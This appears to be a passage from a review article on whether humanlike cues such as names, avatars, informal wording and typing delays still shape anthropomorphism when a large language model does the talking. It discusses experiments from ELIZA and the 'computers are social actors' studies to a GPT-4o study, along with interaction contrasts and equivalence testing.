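# Humanlike design cues in chatbots driven by large language models

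## What are humanlike cues, and why did they work on simple chatbots?

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people, usually in writing. Since the 1960s, designers have given chatbots human touches such as a first name, a portrait, a chatty style, or a word of sympathy when something goes wrong. Researchers call these touches cues, meaning features of a chatbot or its presentation that may prompt anthropomorphism. Anthropomorphism is attributing human characteristics, such as feelings, intentions or a personality, to something that is not human. Companies add cues in the hope that customers will like and trust a more humanlike system. Critics worry that people who attribute understanding to a program may rely on it too much.

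Most of the evidence that cues work comes from rule-based chatbots, which follow prewritten scripts or pattern-matching rules and were poor at conversation. Current chatbots mostly run on a large language model (LLM), which learns from very large amounts of text and generates its replies instead of choosing them from a script. An LLM converses fluently with or without a human name, so it is unclear whether the cues still have any effect.

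### The cue and the attribution

In *On seeing human*, the psychologists Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) defined anthropomorphism as the tendency to read humanlike characteristics, motivations, intentions or emotions into the real or imagined behaviour of nonhuman agents. This widely used definition describes how people think about an agent and doesn't specify how the agent looks or talks.

Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, complain that research on robots often fails to distinguish a machine's humanlike design from people's attribution of human qualities to it. The word "anthropomorphic" may describe a robot's face in one paper and its owner's beliefs in another. They use "humanlikeness" for the design and "anthropomorphism" for the attribution, and point out that either can occur without the other. People attribute intentions to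 machines that were not designed to seem human, and may attribute none to a machine with carefully designed human features. Similarly, some chatbot users thank a nameless help window, while others think of "Emma from support" only as software.

So an experimenter controls the cue but has to measure the attribution, which may not occur. Phillips and de Visser add that the attribution keeps changing. Design features shape a first impression, and the machine's behaviour then reinforces or corrects it. A chatbot's name can affect the user's impression before the chatbot has answered anything, but after that the answers affect it too.

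### Kinds of cue

*Texting with Humanlike Conversational Agents* (Seeger, Pfeiffer and Heinzl, 2021) sorts cues into three types that suit text chatbots well. Identity cues, such as a name, an avatar (the small picture beside the messages) or a label like "assistant", indicate who is supposedly talking. Verbal cues are in the wording, such as the first person, small talk or "I'm sorry to hear that". Nonverbal cues stand in for the pauses and expressions of a face-to-face conversation. In a chat window, these are mainly emoji and the typing delay, a short wait before a reply that the program could have shown at once.

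Other taxonomies group the cues similarly. In *A Taxonomy of Social Cues for Conversational Agents*, Feine, Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2019) include a wider range, counting gender, age, gestures and facial expressions as cues alongside small talk. *Human-like communication in conversational agents*, a review of 61 articles, classifies each behaviour both as verbal, nonverbal or appearance-related and by a second set of categories that includes similarity and responsiveness. The second set is probably more useful here, because a name can make a program resemble a person without helping it respond to what the user just wrote, which was where scripts were weakest.

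Cues can also be divided by whether they are part of the chatbot's words. A surface cue is one that a designer can change without changing what the chatbot says, such as a name, an avatar or a typing delay. A source label, which is what users are told about who or what they are talking to ("a human", "an AI"), is also a surface cue. Verbal cues are part of what the chatbot says, and there is no sharp line between them and conversational sociability, which is how warm, empathetic, curious and adaptive the chatbot's talk is. Emoji are hard to classify because they count as nonverbal but appear inside the message.

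The effect of a cue such as a typing delay depends a good deal on what else is in the chat window. Seeger and colleagues found that nonverbal cues lowered anthropomorphism when used alone but raised it when combined with verbal or identity cues. Perhaps an emoji looks like a pretence when the chatbot has no name and uses stiff language. They also found that anthropomorphism depended heavily on whether the task seemed like work for a computer or for a person, and on how readily the user anthropomorphizes things in general.

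Some cues may be stronger than others. In *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, Lombard and Xu (2021) propose that some cues can evoke a social response on their own because humans evolved to react to them. They list the face, eye gaze, gesture, a human-sounding voice and a humanlike or animal-like shape. They put language in the weaker group because its effect varies so much with the wording. A bottle labelled "drink me" may evoke more of a social reaction than one labelled "drink it", but neither evokes much. By this ranking, a text chatbot has at most a still portrait from the stronger group. Lombard and Xu make an exception relevant to chatbots, since they think responsiveness should be enough by itself to trigger social perception. They say users infer it from several cues together, such as the timing of a reply and whether it follows from the previous message.

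### Why people responded

The earliest chatbot, ELIZA, had few of these cues, but users still began to ascribe understanding and motives to it, including people who knew that it was simple. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, built it in 1966. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who largely hands the patient's statements back as questions. If a user typed that her boyfriend had made her come to the session, ELIZA swapped the pronouns and returned the statement as a question. The program had no representation of boyfriends or unhappiness. Weizenbaum later wrote that it had induced "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

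That account leaves out how much the users contributed. The sociologist Sherry Turkle noticed that some people tried to expose ELIZA as a machine, while many more avoided questions that would confuse it. She thought the second group wanted to keep the illusion going. Noah Wardrip-Fruin, a professor of computational media, describes long sessions with ELIZA as a kind of play, in which users either coax the program into nonsense or help it stay coherent. The evidence from ELIZA is also only observational, with no comparison group and no way to tell which feature of the program mattered.

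In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford University ran controlled experiments in a line of work known as "computers are social actors". Schechtman describes their method as taking a robust finding about how people treat each other, replacing one of the people with a computer, and running the experiment again.

The classic example is politeness. People rate someone's performance more kindly when that person asks for the rating than when a third party does. Nass and colleagues tested whether people treat computers the same way, first with a text-based machine and then with one that spoke, using 30 people each time. In the spoken version, the computer tutored each participant, gave a test, and then praised its own performance. Participants then answered 21 questions about how well the computer had done, a third of them on that same computer, a third on another computer across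 the room, and a third on paper. Those who answered on the same computer rated it clearly higher. The experimenters had deliberately chosen expert computer users, who denied that they had been polite to a computer.

Ten people per group is very few, and researchers who re-ran early experiments of this type about thirty years later no longer found the effect on desktop computers. The original finding had other support, though. In an experiment with 48 people, Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995), in *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, used a minimal set of cues to give computers a dominant or a submissive personality, and people responded as they would to similar human personalities. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, review the whole series and argue that people apply social rules to computers mindlessly. In their account, a cue triggers a habit learned from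 dealing with people, such as politeness or gender stereotyping, and people follow it without thinking about whether a computer warrants it.

This explanation made social responses hard to measure with a questionnaire, because people may respond socially to a machine while denying that it is anything like a person. Kim and Sundar (2012), in *Anthropomorphism of computers*, proposed distinguishing mindful anthropomorphism, which is judging a system humanlike when asked directly, from mindless anthropomorphism, which is describing it in social terms, such as "friendly", without making that judgement. They varied whether a health website had a humanlike agent and how interactive it was, and found evidence of the mindless kind. Participants who denied treating the site in human terms were more inclined to give it personal traits. It remains unsettled which of the two drives social behaviour,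 and the University of Florida's *The Psychological Mechanisms Behind Users' Social Response to Emerging Technologies* describes the earlier findings as mixed. The mindless measure is also open to doubt, since a person can call a website friendly figuratively, as one calls a colour warm.

Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo address the broader question of when people anthropomorphize. They propose a three-factor theory with one cognitive cause and two motives.

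- Elicited agent knowledge is what a person already knows about humans, together with how easily it comes to mind and how well it seems to apply.
- Effectance motivation is the wish to understand and predict what an agent does. It grows when the agent is puzzling.
- Sociality motivation is the desire for contact and affiliation. A lonely person has more of it.

Cues act mainly on the first of these. People know more about being human than about being anything else, so that knowledge always comes to mind easily, and a human feature makes it come more easily still. Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, an article about Epley's research, gives eyes and a voice as examples of features that can have this effect when an inanimate object has them. *Older adults' social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts* applies the same reasoning to virtual humans, whose appearance, behaviour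 and expression make people's ideas about humans easier to bring to mind.

The two motives depend on the user and the situation, so the theory explains more than the mindlessness account does. It can explain why ELIZA affected people even though it had few cues. Most people who tried the program didn't understand how it worked, and it offered them a listener. The theory also gives a reason to expect the same name or avatar to affect some users a lot and others hardly at all.

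### Emma and ChatBotX

By 2017, developers had put more than 100,000 chatbots on Facebook Messenger in under a year, and companies wanted to know how to present them. Later experiments largely resembled the one in *Living up to the chatbot hype* (Araujo, 2018). Participants had up to three minutes in a Messenger-like window to change the delivery address on a fictitious flower order. Some chatted with Emma, which wrote informally, and they opened with "hello" and closed with "good bye". The others used ChatBotX, which wrote in formal, computer-like language, and they typed "start" and "quit" instead. Neither chatbot had a picture.

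Araujo also varied how the instructions introduced the agent. Half the instructions mentioned only "a virtual agent", while the other half described an agent that ran on artificial intelligence and used machine learning to converse. Combining this factor with the first gave four groups. Of the 207 people who took part, 175 remained after exclusions. Most recruits came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

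Afterwards the participants rated the chatbot on three measures. For mindful anthropomorphism, they placed it on scales between opposites such as "humanlike" and "machinelike". For mindless anthropomorphism, they rated how well "likeable", "sociable", "friendly" and "personal" described it. For social presence, a user's sense of being in contact with someone, they answered questions such as how alone they had felt.

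| Measure | Scale | Emma's lead over ChatBotX, everyone | After the AI introduction | After the neutral introduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mindless anthropomorphism | 10 points | 1.39 | about 2.4 | about 0.3 |
| Mindful anthropomorphism | 7 points | 1.17 | 1.65 | about 0.7 |
| Social presence | 10 points | no reliable difference | 1.03 | no reliable difference |

The figures marked "about" are calculated from the differences that Araujo reports. Overall, Emma scored higher by a little over half a standard deviation (the typical spread between participants) on the mindless measure and by about two thirds of a standard deviation on the mindful one. These are solid effects for changes that are so easy to make. The social-actors work would not lead one to expect the increase in mindful ratings. Araujo suggests that people may find it easier to see a conversational agent in human terms than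 to see a website that way. Still, the average mindful rating across both chatbots was 3.59, on the machine side of the midpoint, which left plenty of room for a cue to raise it.

The split by introduction shows an interaction effect, which is a change in one factor's effect when another factor changes. For mindless anthropomorphism, nearly all of Emma's lead appeared among people who had read about artificial intelligence. This was largely because ChatBotX's mindless ratings were 1.29 points lower after the AI introduction than after the neutral one. Araujo's explanation is that, without human cues, the mention of AI made people more aware that they were dealing with a machine. So even in the model experiment, the effect of the cues depended on a line in the instructions.

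The experiment also can't isolate the effect of any single cue, because the name, the style of language, and the words for starting and stopping all changed together. The informal language could account for the entire result, with the name contributing nothing. Those two cues also differ in type, since the name is a surface cue and the style is part of the talk. Not knowing their separate effects mattered little to a company that wanted a friendlier scripted chatbot, because it could adopt all the changes at once, but it matters much more to anyone who wants to know what a name would do on an LLM.

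The cues had no overall effect on social presence. Araujo suggests that back-and-forth dialogue in a messaging window may be enough to create a sense of contact, whatever the chatbot's name and manner. If so, social presence already didn't depend on the added cues in 2018, even with a chatbot that could do little more than change an address.

The findings about the company are weaker. The humanlike cues had no significant effect on satisfaction or on attitudes to the flower shop. They did raise emotional connection, measured by agreement with the statements that the company "actually cares about me" and "really understands me". Araujo reports a gain of 0.53 points on a seven-point scale and attributes part of it to social presence, which is hard to reconcile with the cues not reliably changing social presence. The standard errors in this analysis are also oddly small, at 0.041 for the total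 effect against more than 0.18 for the other two outcomes, even though the people were the same and the scales were similar. If the error were as large as it was for those outcomes, the overall gain would probably still be significant, but the part attributed to social presence might well not be.

Many similar experiments followed. Yanxia, Shijia and Yuyang (2023) pooled 42 articles, with 82 samples and 72,782 data points, in *A meta-analysis of the effect of chatbot anthropomorphism on the customer journey*. They conclude that anthropomorphism improves customers' responses over the course of their dealings with a company. They also found that it does not increase negative attitudes, despite fears that a too-human chatbot would put people off. The benefit varied with how the service turned out, the chatbot's gender and where the sample came from. Social presence cues, emotional messages and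 combinations of cues all significantly affected how humanlike customers found the chatbot.

Since the article appeared a year after ChatGPT's release, it is best read as evidence about earlier chatbots. It supports the claims that cues could change how customers perceived a chatbot, and that customers who perceived it as more humanlike tended to respond better. The second claim is less useful to a designer than it sounds, because a customer who got what she wanted may rate the chatbot both more humanlike and more satisfactory without either rating causing the other.

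### What a language model changes

Emma was warm because someone had designed it to be. A chatbot of that generation typically matched the user's message to one of the requests its designer had foreseen, then returned the line the designer had written for it. Friendliness was an optional addition and appeared only in scripted lines.

An LLM generates its social talk, such as a sympathetic reply to a user with a lost parcel, instead of using lines that someone wrote in advance. Developers first train it to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text that people mostly wrote for other people. That text includes apologies, jokes, condolences and small talk, and the model learns their patterns along with everything else. Further training on examples and ratings of replies then shifts it towards a particular manner, usually a polite and helpful one. The company that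 runs the chatbot can also add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation and that users usually do not see. The prompt may set a name, a tone and a list of forbidden subjects.

Araujo's 2018 experiment started with a stiff chatbot and added informal language to it. LLMs use informal and attentive language by default, some of it humanlike in ways that no one requested, so an experimenter who wants a stiff chatbot has to instruct the model to talk like one. Surface cues such as names have changed far less. A designer can still call a chatbot Emma or ChatBotX, but under either name it can now follow the conversation, recall what the user said ten messages ago and ask a sensible question about it. Users seldom need to avoid whatever would break the illusion, as ELIZA's users did.

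Lombard and Xu's ranking therefore looks less secure. They placed language among the weaker cues based on evidence from labels, websites and scripted agents, and they thought responsiveness was powerful enough to work alone. An LLM's responsiveness comes through its language. A portrait beside the chat window may still have a stronger effect than the words, as their ranking implies, but the experiments behind that ranking did not include LLM-generated language.

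## How could fluent conversation change the effect of a cue?

An LLM's replies already make a fairly good impression, which could change in at least five ways what a name or portrait adds.

### Five patterns

In the simplest case, the cue adds the same amount as before. If people respond to a human name out of habit, as Nass and Moon argued, they don't weigh it against the conversation. An experiment would then find that fluent conversation and a human name each raise ratings, and that their combined effect is the sum of the two.

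A cue might instead add less, because fluent conversation already signals humanness. In the theory of Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, cues bring to mind what a person knows about humans. A few minutes of attentive conversation should do that too, so a portrait would raise a fluent chatbot's ratings less than a clumsy one's.

Cues may also matter only when the conversation is poor, because people judge by appearances when they have little else to go on. A portrait would then help a clumsy chatbot but have no measurable effect for a fluent one. This is hard to distinguish from a merely reduced effect in an experiment with only two levels of conversation quality. With several levels, an effect that shrinks because cues and fluency overlap should fade gradually as the conversation improves, while an effect that depends on users having little else to judge by should disappear at a fairly low level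 of quality, once the conversation tells them enough.

Fluent conversation could also make a cue more effective, because the chatbot then behaves as the cue suggests. When a chatbot called Emma misunderstands every other message, the name seems superficial. If Emma remembers that the user's sister is ill and asks after her, the name fits the behaviour, and the user may begin to think of Emma as someone. The name would then raise ratings more for the fluent chatbot than for the clumsy one.

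Finally, the cue might backfire, so that a fluent chatbot gets lower ratings with it than without it. One possible reason is that the cue raises expectations. A user who sees a human face may expect the chatbot to remember last week's conversation, and be more annoyed when it doesn't. Another possible reason is that the cue seems fake. A user who knows she is talking to software may resent a smiling portrait as an attempt to fool her. More fluent conversation should reduce the disappointment but could increase the suspicion, because a wary user has more to suspect when the chatbot talks convincingly.

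Fluent conversation need not change a cue's effect in the same way on every measure. A portrait could raise ratings of humanlikeness and lower trust in the same conversation, so a result on one questionnaire isn't enough to predict the result on another.

### The interaction contrast

To tell the patterns apart, an experimenter needs at least four groups. Two of them use a clumsy chatbot, without the cue ("neither") or with it ("cue only"). The other two use a fluent chatbot, again without the cue ("talk only") or with it ("both"). The interaction contrast combines the four average ratings:

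(both − talk only) − (cue only − neither)

The first bracket is the cue's effect when the chatbot is fluent, and the second is its effect when the chatbot is clumsy. The contrast is therefore how much fluency changes the cue's effect. In the invented example below, the cue is a human name and the ratings are on a seven-point scale of humanlikeness.

| What the name does for the fluent chatbot | Neither | Cue only | Talk only | Both | Contrast |
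|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the same amount | 3.0 | 3.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 |
| Adds less | 3.0 | 3.8 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5 |
| Adds more | 3.0 | 3.8 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 1.3 − 0.8 = +0.5 |

Researchers have to report the name's effect on each chatbot as well as the contrast between the two effects, because different patterns can produce a contrast with the same sign. A negative contrast can mean that the name helps the fluent chatbot less than the clumsy one, does nothing for it, or harms it. A positive contrast can occur even when the name helps neither chatbot. Suppose the name lowers the clumsy chatbot's rating from 3.0 to 2.5, because users expected more from a chatbot called Emma, and leaves the fluent one's at 5.0. The contrast is again +0.5.

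A ceiling effect, where scores are too near the top of the rating scale to show a further increase, can also produce a negative contrast by itself. If a fluent chatbot without a name already averages 6.6 out of 7, a name can raise the average by at most 0.4. If a name raises the clumsy chatbot's average by 0.8, the contrast is −0.4 or lower, even if people care about the name as much with the fluent chatbot as with the clumsy one.

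*Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors* gives a likely example of a ceiling effect. Politeness did not reliably improve people's ratings of a robot arm that worked correctly, but the impolite version already had high ratings. The impolite version of a mobile robot had slightly lower ratings, and politeness improved them noticeably. The paper favors the ceiling effect as an explanation and warns against concluding that politeness made no difference to how people saw the arm.

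A ceiling effect can hide a cue's benefit, but it can't explain why a cue lowers ratings. In other cases, researchers can look for a ceiling effect by checking how many participants chose the highest score and whether ratings vary less for the fluent chatbot than for the clumsy one.

### When a test finds no effect

Two of the five patterns involve a claim that something is zero. If a cue adds the same amount as before, the contrast is zero, and if it matters only when the conversation is poor, its effect on a fluent chatbot is zero. Ordinary significance tests cannot support such claims. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when data at least that extreme would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no effect. When a result is not significant, the cue may have no effect, or the experiment may have had too few participants, or participants who varied too much, to detect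 one.

Researchers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, searched the journal *Social Psychological and Personality Science* and found the words "no effect" in 108 articles. Almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant result.

It is also easy to mistake a difference in significance for a difference in effect. Suppose a name raises a clumsy chatbot's rating by 0.5, which is significant, and a fluent chatbot's by 0.4, which just misses significance. The two effects are nearly identical, so these results don't show that the name works only on clumsy chatbots. Only a direct test of the difference between the effects can show that they differ, and that takes far more people than a test of either effect alone.

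An equivalence test checks whether the data can rule out every effect large enough to matter. The most common version is the "two one-sided tests" procedure. The researcher first chooses the smallest effect that would matter, say 0.3 points in either direction. The researcher then tests the hypothesis that the true effect is 0.3 or more and, separately, the hypothesis that it is −0.3 or less. If the data contradict both, the researcher can conclude that any real effect is too small to matter.

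Lakens works through a case from moral psychology. In an experiment with about 20 people per group, people who had seen organic food judged other people's wrongdoing more harshly. A replication with 184 people found averages of 5.22 with organic food and 5.25 without, on a seven-point scale. The bounds were ±0.384 points. Each test takes the distance between the observed difference and one of the bounds and divides it by the standard error, which measures the uncertainty in that difference and was about 0.13:

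(0.03 + 0.384) / 0.13 ≈ 3.1 and (0.03 − 0.384) / 0.13 ≈ −2.7

Both results are beyond the critical value of about 1.65, so the replication rules out effects larger than 0.384 points. A 90% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, can give the same decision. If the whole interval lies between the bounds, the effect is negligible by the researcher's standard. If it extends past a bound and also includes zero, the experiment is inconclusive.

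The result depends on the bounds. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, suggest asking what smallest difference would still support the theory or change what practitioners do. For chatbots, the older experiments offer a benchmark. Emma scored 1.17 points higher than ChatBotX on mindful anthropomorphism, so a researcher might treat anything under a quarter of that as negligible. When there is no better guide, Lakens allows researchers to use the smallest effect that the available sample could detect. This seems too generous here, because a small experiment would have wide bounds, and researchers could then dismiss a fairly useful cue as negligible.

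Narrower equivalence bounds require more participants. Lakens calculates that an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the true effect is exactly zero requires 70 people per group with bounds of 0.5 standard deviations, 191 with bounds of 0.3, and 429 with bounds of 0.2.

### Experiments before language models

Fluent conversation can make a cue redundant only if the conversation itself makes a chatbot seem human, and there is decent evidence that it does. Schuetzler, Grimes and Giboney (2020) had 450 people chat with agents of varying conversational skill over a series of studies. People found the more skilled agents more socially present and more humanlike. Skill included tailoring, meaning that replies respond to what the user has just said, and variability, meaning that the agent doesn't keep repeating the same phrases. The second study included a condition to separate the two.

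In *Chatbot vs. human*, Klein and Utz (2024) compared chatbots with human advisers in three online experiments on advice for students, and varied how responsive the conversation was. Responsiveness increased likability, warmth and satisfaction. Participants still considered human advisers more competent and were more willing to use them, but did not enjoy chatting with them more. These results appeared only after Klein and Utz pooled the data, and the individual experiments gave no clear support for the hypotheses, so the effects are probably modest.

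Neither project shows whether fluent conversation changes the effect of a name or portrait. The most informative experiment on that question is in *The Influence of Anthropomorphic Cues on Patients’ Perceived Anthropomorphism, Social Presence* (Li, Luximon and Zhang, 2023). In May 2022, 103 people in China watched six videos of a patient consulting a chatbot that directs people to a suitable doctor. The videos covered every combination of three visual designs and two styles of wording. The chatbot had no picture, a still portrait, or an animated cartoon face that smiled and winked. Its wording was either humanlike, with greetings, thanks and the name Xiaoling, or machine-like, with commands such as "start" and "quit" and the name "service assistant". Participants watched the videos in random order and rated each on seven-point scales.

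| Picture | Mindless, machine-like wording | Mindless, humanlike wording | Mindful, machine-like wording | Mindful, humanlike wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.20 | 5.50 | 3.43 | 4.65 |
| Still portrait | 4.52 | 5.49 | 3.73 | 4.82 |
| Animated face | 4.98 | 5.81 | 4.12 | 5.01 |

On mindless anthropomorphism (how likable, sociable and friendly the chatbot seemed), the portrait added 0.32 points to the machine-like version and nothing to the humanlike one, a contrast of −0.33. The portrait seems to matter only when the conversation is poor. Its lack of effect in the humanlike version is more than a failure to reach significance. Even if people's ratings of the two humanlike videos were unrelated, the spread of scores implies a 90% interval of about −0.22 to 0.20 for the portrait's effect, which excludes a gain of 0.32.

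The animated face, by contrast, added 0.78 points under machine-like wording and 0.31 under humanlike wording, so its effect shrank but did not disappear. The same experiment therefore produced two of the patterns, depending on the strength of the cue. A ceiling can't fully explain the portrait's result, because scores with the animated face rose above 5.50. It may have contributed, though, since the standard deviation for the chatbot without a picture fell from 1.52 under machine-like wording to 0.90 under humanlike wording, as happens when scores bunch towards the top.

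Li and colleagues found no significant interaction between wording and appearance for mindful anthropomorphism. The averages still differed in the same direction, with contrasts of −0.13 for the portrait and −0.33 for the animated face, so the result doesn't show that wording left the effect of appearance on mindful ratings unchanged. The mindless ratings may matter more in practice, because they predicted trust in the chatbot in a statistical model of the same answers, while mindful ratings had no direct link with it. However, all these answers came from the same questionnaires, so people who simply liked a video could have scored it highly on everything.

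The experiment is a weak stand-in for a conversation with an LLM, however. Participants watched a five-sentence exchange for about a minute and typed nothing themselves. The humanlike version was more polite, but both versions asked about the symptoms, asked for more detail and recommended a doctor. Li and colleagues therefore tested whether a portrait adds to a friendly script with a human name, not whether it adds to a chatbot that can hold a conversation.

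Eun Go and S. Shyam Sundar came closer to that in *Humanizing chatbots* (2019). Their 141 participants used an online shop's live chat to choose a camera for a friend's birthday. The experiment varied whether the agent had a humanlike avatar or only a speech bubble, whether a message introduced it as a chatbot or a person, and how interactive it was. According to Penn State's *Adding human touch to unchatty chatbots may lead to bigger letdown*, a human wrote every reply. The more interactive version differed only in that its replies repeated part of what the participant had just written.

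Even this small change was enough to compensate for the lack of an avatar, which suggests that conversation and appearance are partly redundant. But Go and Sundar also found that a less interactive agent disappointed people when it had an avatar, and that they responded better to one without an avatar. They argue that an avatar leads people to expect a real exchange. Telling people that the agent was human also raised those expectations.

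These two findings are hard to reconcile. If interactivity makes an avatar redundant, the avatar should help the unresponsive agent more than the responsive one, and the contrast should be negative. If the avatar disappoints people only when the agent is unresponsive, the contrast should be positive. Both could hold on a single measure only if the avatar hurt the responsive agent even more than the unresponsive one. More likely, they hold for different measures, such as how much dialogue people felt there was and how they judged the agent overall. Each of the eight conditions had only about 18 people, so some of the pattern may also be due to chance.

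The disappointment finding is fairly reassuring for designers of LLM chatbots. An avatar does harm when the conversation is worse than the avatar led people to expect, and an LLM seldom does worse than a chatbot that repeats part of a user's message. But people may expect more now than they did in 2019.

Seeger and colleagues found that nonverbal cues, such as emoji, backfire unless verbal or identity cues accompany them. This suggests that a cue can help more when other humanlike cues are present, and that the difference can be large enough to reverse the cue's effect. If humanlike wording can do this for emoji, fluent conversation might too. But a chatbot that follows what the user says is different from one that uses a fixed set of humanlike phrases, and the result for emoji need not apply to names or portraits.

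### Habituation

People may have got used to machines that behave socially, in which case a cue could lose its effect however well or badly the chatbot converses. The argument so far is instead based on the assumption that people's readiness to respond to cues stays the same while chatbots improve.

The main evidence comes from *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023). CASA stands for "computers are social actors". Heyselaar repeated the text-based version of the 1994 politeness experiment by Nass and colleagues, in which a computer tutor praised itself. In the replication, 74 people evaluated the tutor on the same computer and 58 on an identical one in the next room. The average rating in 1994 was 5.6 among people who answered on the same computer and 4.5 among those who moved to another. In the replication, both groups averaged 5.7.

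Heyselaar's figures imply a 90% interval for the politeness effect of roughly −0.32 to 0.26 standard deviations. The original effect was well over one standard deviation, so the replication rules out anything close to it, but not a small effect of, say, 0.2.

Heyselaar's explanation is novelty. In the early 1990s even experienced users mostly typed documents and email, and a computer that praised itself was new. Heyselaar explains the mixed results of other experiments the same way. People responded socially to a talking navigation system in 2005 and to a lost robot in 2016, but not to a text chatbot in 2003 or to robots in 2021. This sorting looks rather convenient, because it requires robots to have stopped being novel between 2016 and 2021, although most people still had little contact with them.

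Heyselaar also suggests that people now assume computers share information over a network, so participants may have been polite on both machines. Both groups averaged 5.7, which fits this explanation because it is close to the polite score from 1994 and well above the franker 4.5. Comparing American students in the 1990s with Dutch students in 2022 is risky, but the replication had no better baseline because it left out the group that answered on paper. That group's ratings might have shown what people said when they weren't answering on a computer.

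Heyselaar draws the strong conclusion that chatbots, too, may stop being social actors for their users within a generation. The experiment counts against the original claim that social responses to media are automatic and unaffected by experience, but it is much weaker evidence about cues. The computer called itself "this computer", never "I", and had no name, picture or voice, because the 1994 design deliberately excluded them. Participants therefore had no humanlike cues to respond to, and they couldn't hold a conversation with the computer. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) sensibly treats the open question as which configurations of a computer make it a social actor again.

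Petrasch and Jucks (2026), in *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, argue that chatbots are still an emerging technology and give off richer social cues than a desktop computer. They showed 327 students recordings of a chatbot in scenarios that ended with an ambiguous remark. In one, a student finds the cafeteria locked and sarcastically thanks the chatbot for sending her there. Participants tended to expect the chatbot to detect the sarcasm, though it had no way of knowing the cafeteria was locked. People make the same mistake about one another, but the experiment had no human listener for comparison, and participants may simply have overestimated the software. Nearly two thirds of them also had extensive experience with chatbots, which casts doubt on calling the technology "emerging".

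Experience might change social responses without removing them. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes a proposal that people who often deal with machines develop social habits specific to machines, which replace the habits they learned with people. A user could then enjoy chatting with Emma and see no need to spare Emma's feelings in a review. *One size fits all?* reports that people acted less prosocially towards robots than they do towards humans, which would fit this proposal as well as it fits habituation. If the proposal is right, a test that finds no politeness towards a chatbot is poor evidence that names and portraits no longer affect users.

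Habituation also complicates comparisons between old and new experiments. If a human name has less effect with an LLM chatbot today than it had with Emma, the cause could be the more fluent conversation or the experience users have gained with chatbots since then. Testing both the clumsy chatbot and a fluent one in the same experiment, with today's users, would help separate the two explanations. The name's effect with the clumsy chatbot should be smaller than Araujo found if users have become habituated, and about the same if fluent conversation makes the name redundant.

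## Do names, avatars and typing behaviour still matter when a language model does the talking?

The experiments described so far relied on scripts, videos or a human typist. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, gave humanlike cues to a live LLM and let people chat with it. Their second study had 2,400 participants, 400 each from the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. They chatted in their own language about everyday subjects with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones. Participants knew they were talking to an LLM, which was instructed not to pretend to be human.

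### A bundle of cues on GPT-4o

The experiment varied two factors, which gave four versions of the chatbot, each tested with about 600 people. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call the first factor "design characteristics". The humanlike version was named Alex (or a local equivalent) and had a person emoji as its portrait. It wrote informally, with colloquialisms and emoji, and its replies varied in length. It was also instructed to vary its response speed, as a person who sometimes pauses would. The machine-like version had features such as a robot emoji and gave quick, uniform replies in a neutral tone.

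The second factor was conversational sociability. The sociable version was warm and empathetic, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style. The other version kept mainly to facts and the task.

Only some of the cues in the first factor are surface cues. The name and portrait don't change the chatbot's words, but the informal tone and varying length do. The delay may not have worked at all. The researchers created the four versions by changing the system prompt, and telling an LLM to vary its speed doesn't let it delay a reply. Unless the chat window added pauses, users would have noticed a difference only because longer replies take longer to appear.

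Participants then rated the chatbot on a five-point scale from machine-like to humanlike. The table shows how much higher each version scored than the one with neither humanlike design nor sociable talk.

| | Factual talk | Sociable talk |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-like design | baseline | +0.18 |
| Humanlike design | +0.21 | +0.39 |

The design cues added 0.21 points both when the talk was factual and when it was sociable (0.39 − 0.18). The interaction contrast is therefore zero to two decimal places, so the effects of the cues and the style of talk seem to add together.

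That figure is imprecise because it is the difference between two effects, each with a standard error of 0.069. Its own standard error is therefore √2 × 0.069, or about 0.098, and its 95% interval runs from about −0.19 to 0.19. The true effect of the design cues could be 0.3 points with factual talk and only 0.1 with sociable talk, or the reverse, and the difference might well have gone undetected in this experiment. Ruling out a difference of more than 0.1 points, which is half the cues' effect, would take about 4,900 people per group if the true difference were zero.

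The experiment gives clearer evidence on whether the cues work at all on a sociable LLM. Even when the conversation was warm, this set of cues raised ratings of humanlikeness, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.34 points.

However, even the least sociable version was still GPT-4o, which understood what people wrote and gave relevant, well-written answers. The study therefore compared levels of warmth. It can't show whether fluency weakens a cue, because no group talked to a clumsy chatbot.

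The closest comparison, though a rough one, is with Araujo's 2018 experiment, in which the humanlike chatbot, Emma, also combined a name with informal language. Emma scored about two thirds of a standard deviation higher on mindful anthropomorphism than the less humanlike version. The standard errors that Schimmelpfennig and colleagues report imply that their design cues had an effect of about 0.17 standard deviations, a quarter as large. The smaller effect is at best suggestive evidence that fluent conversation made the cues partly redundant, because users may also have got used to them, and the two experiments differed in their tasks, questions and participants.

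GPT-4o's usual manner further complicates the comparison. In the team's first study, where the chatbot had an ordinary friendly prompt, 68% of people called it somewhat or completely humanlike. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues consider their second study a conservative test because every version started from a model with strong social skills. But the researchers instructed the machine-like versions to be plainer than GPT-4o normally is. Some of the measured gain may come from suppressing the model's usual manner in the comparison groups. If so, adding a name and emoji to the ordinary product would have a smaller effect than the one measured.

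### Trust and engagement

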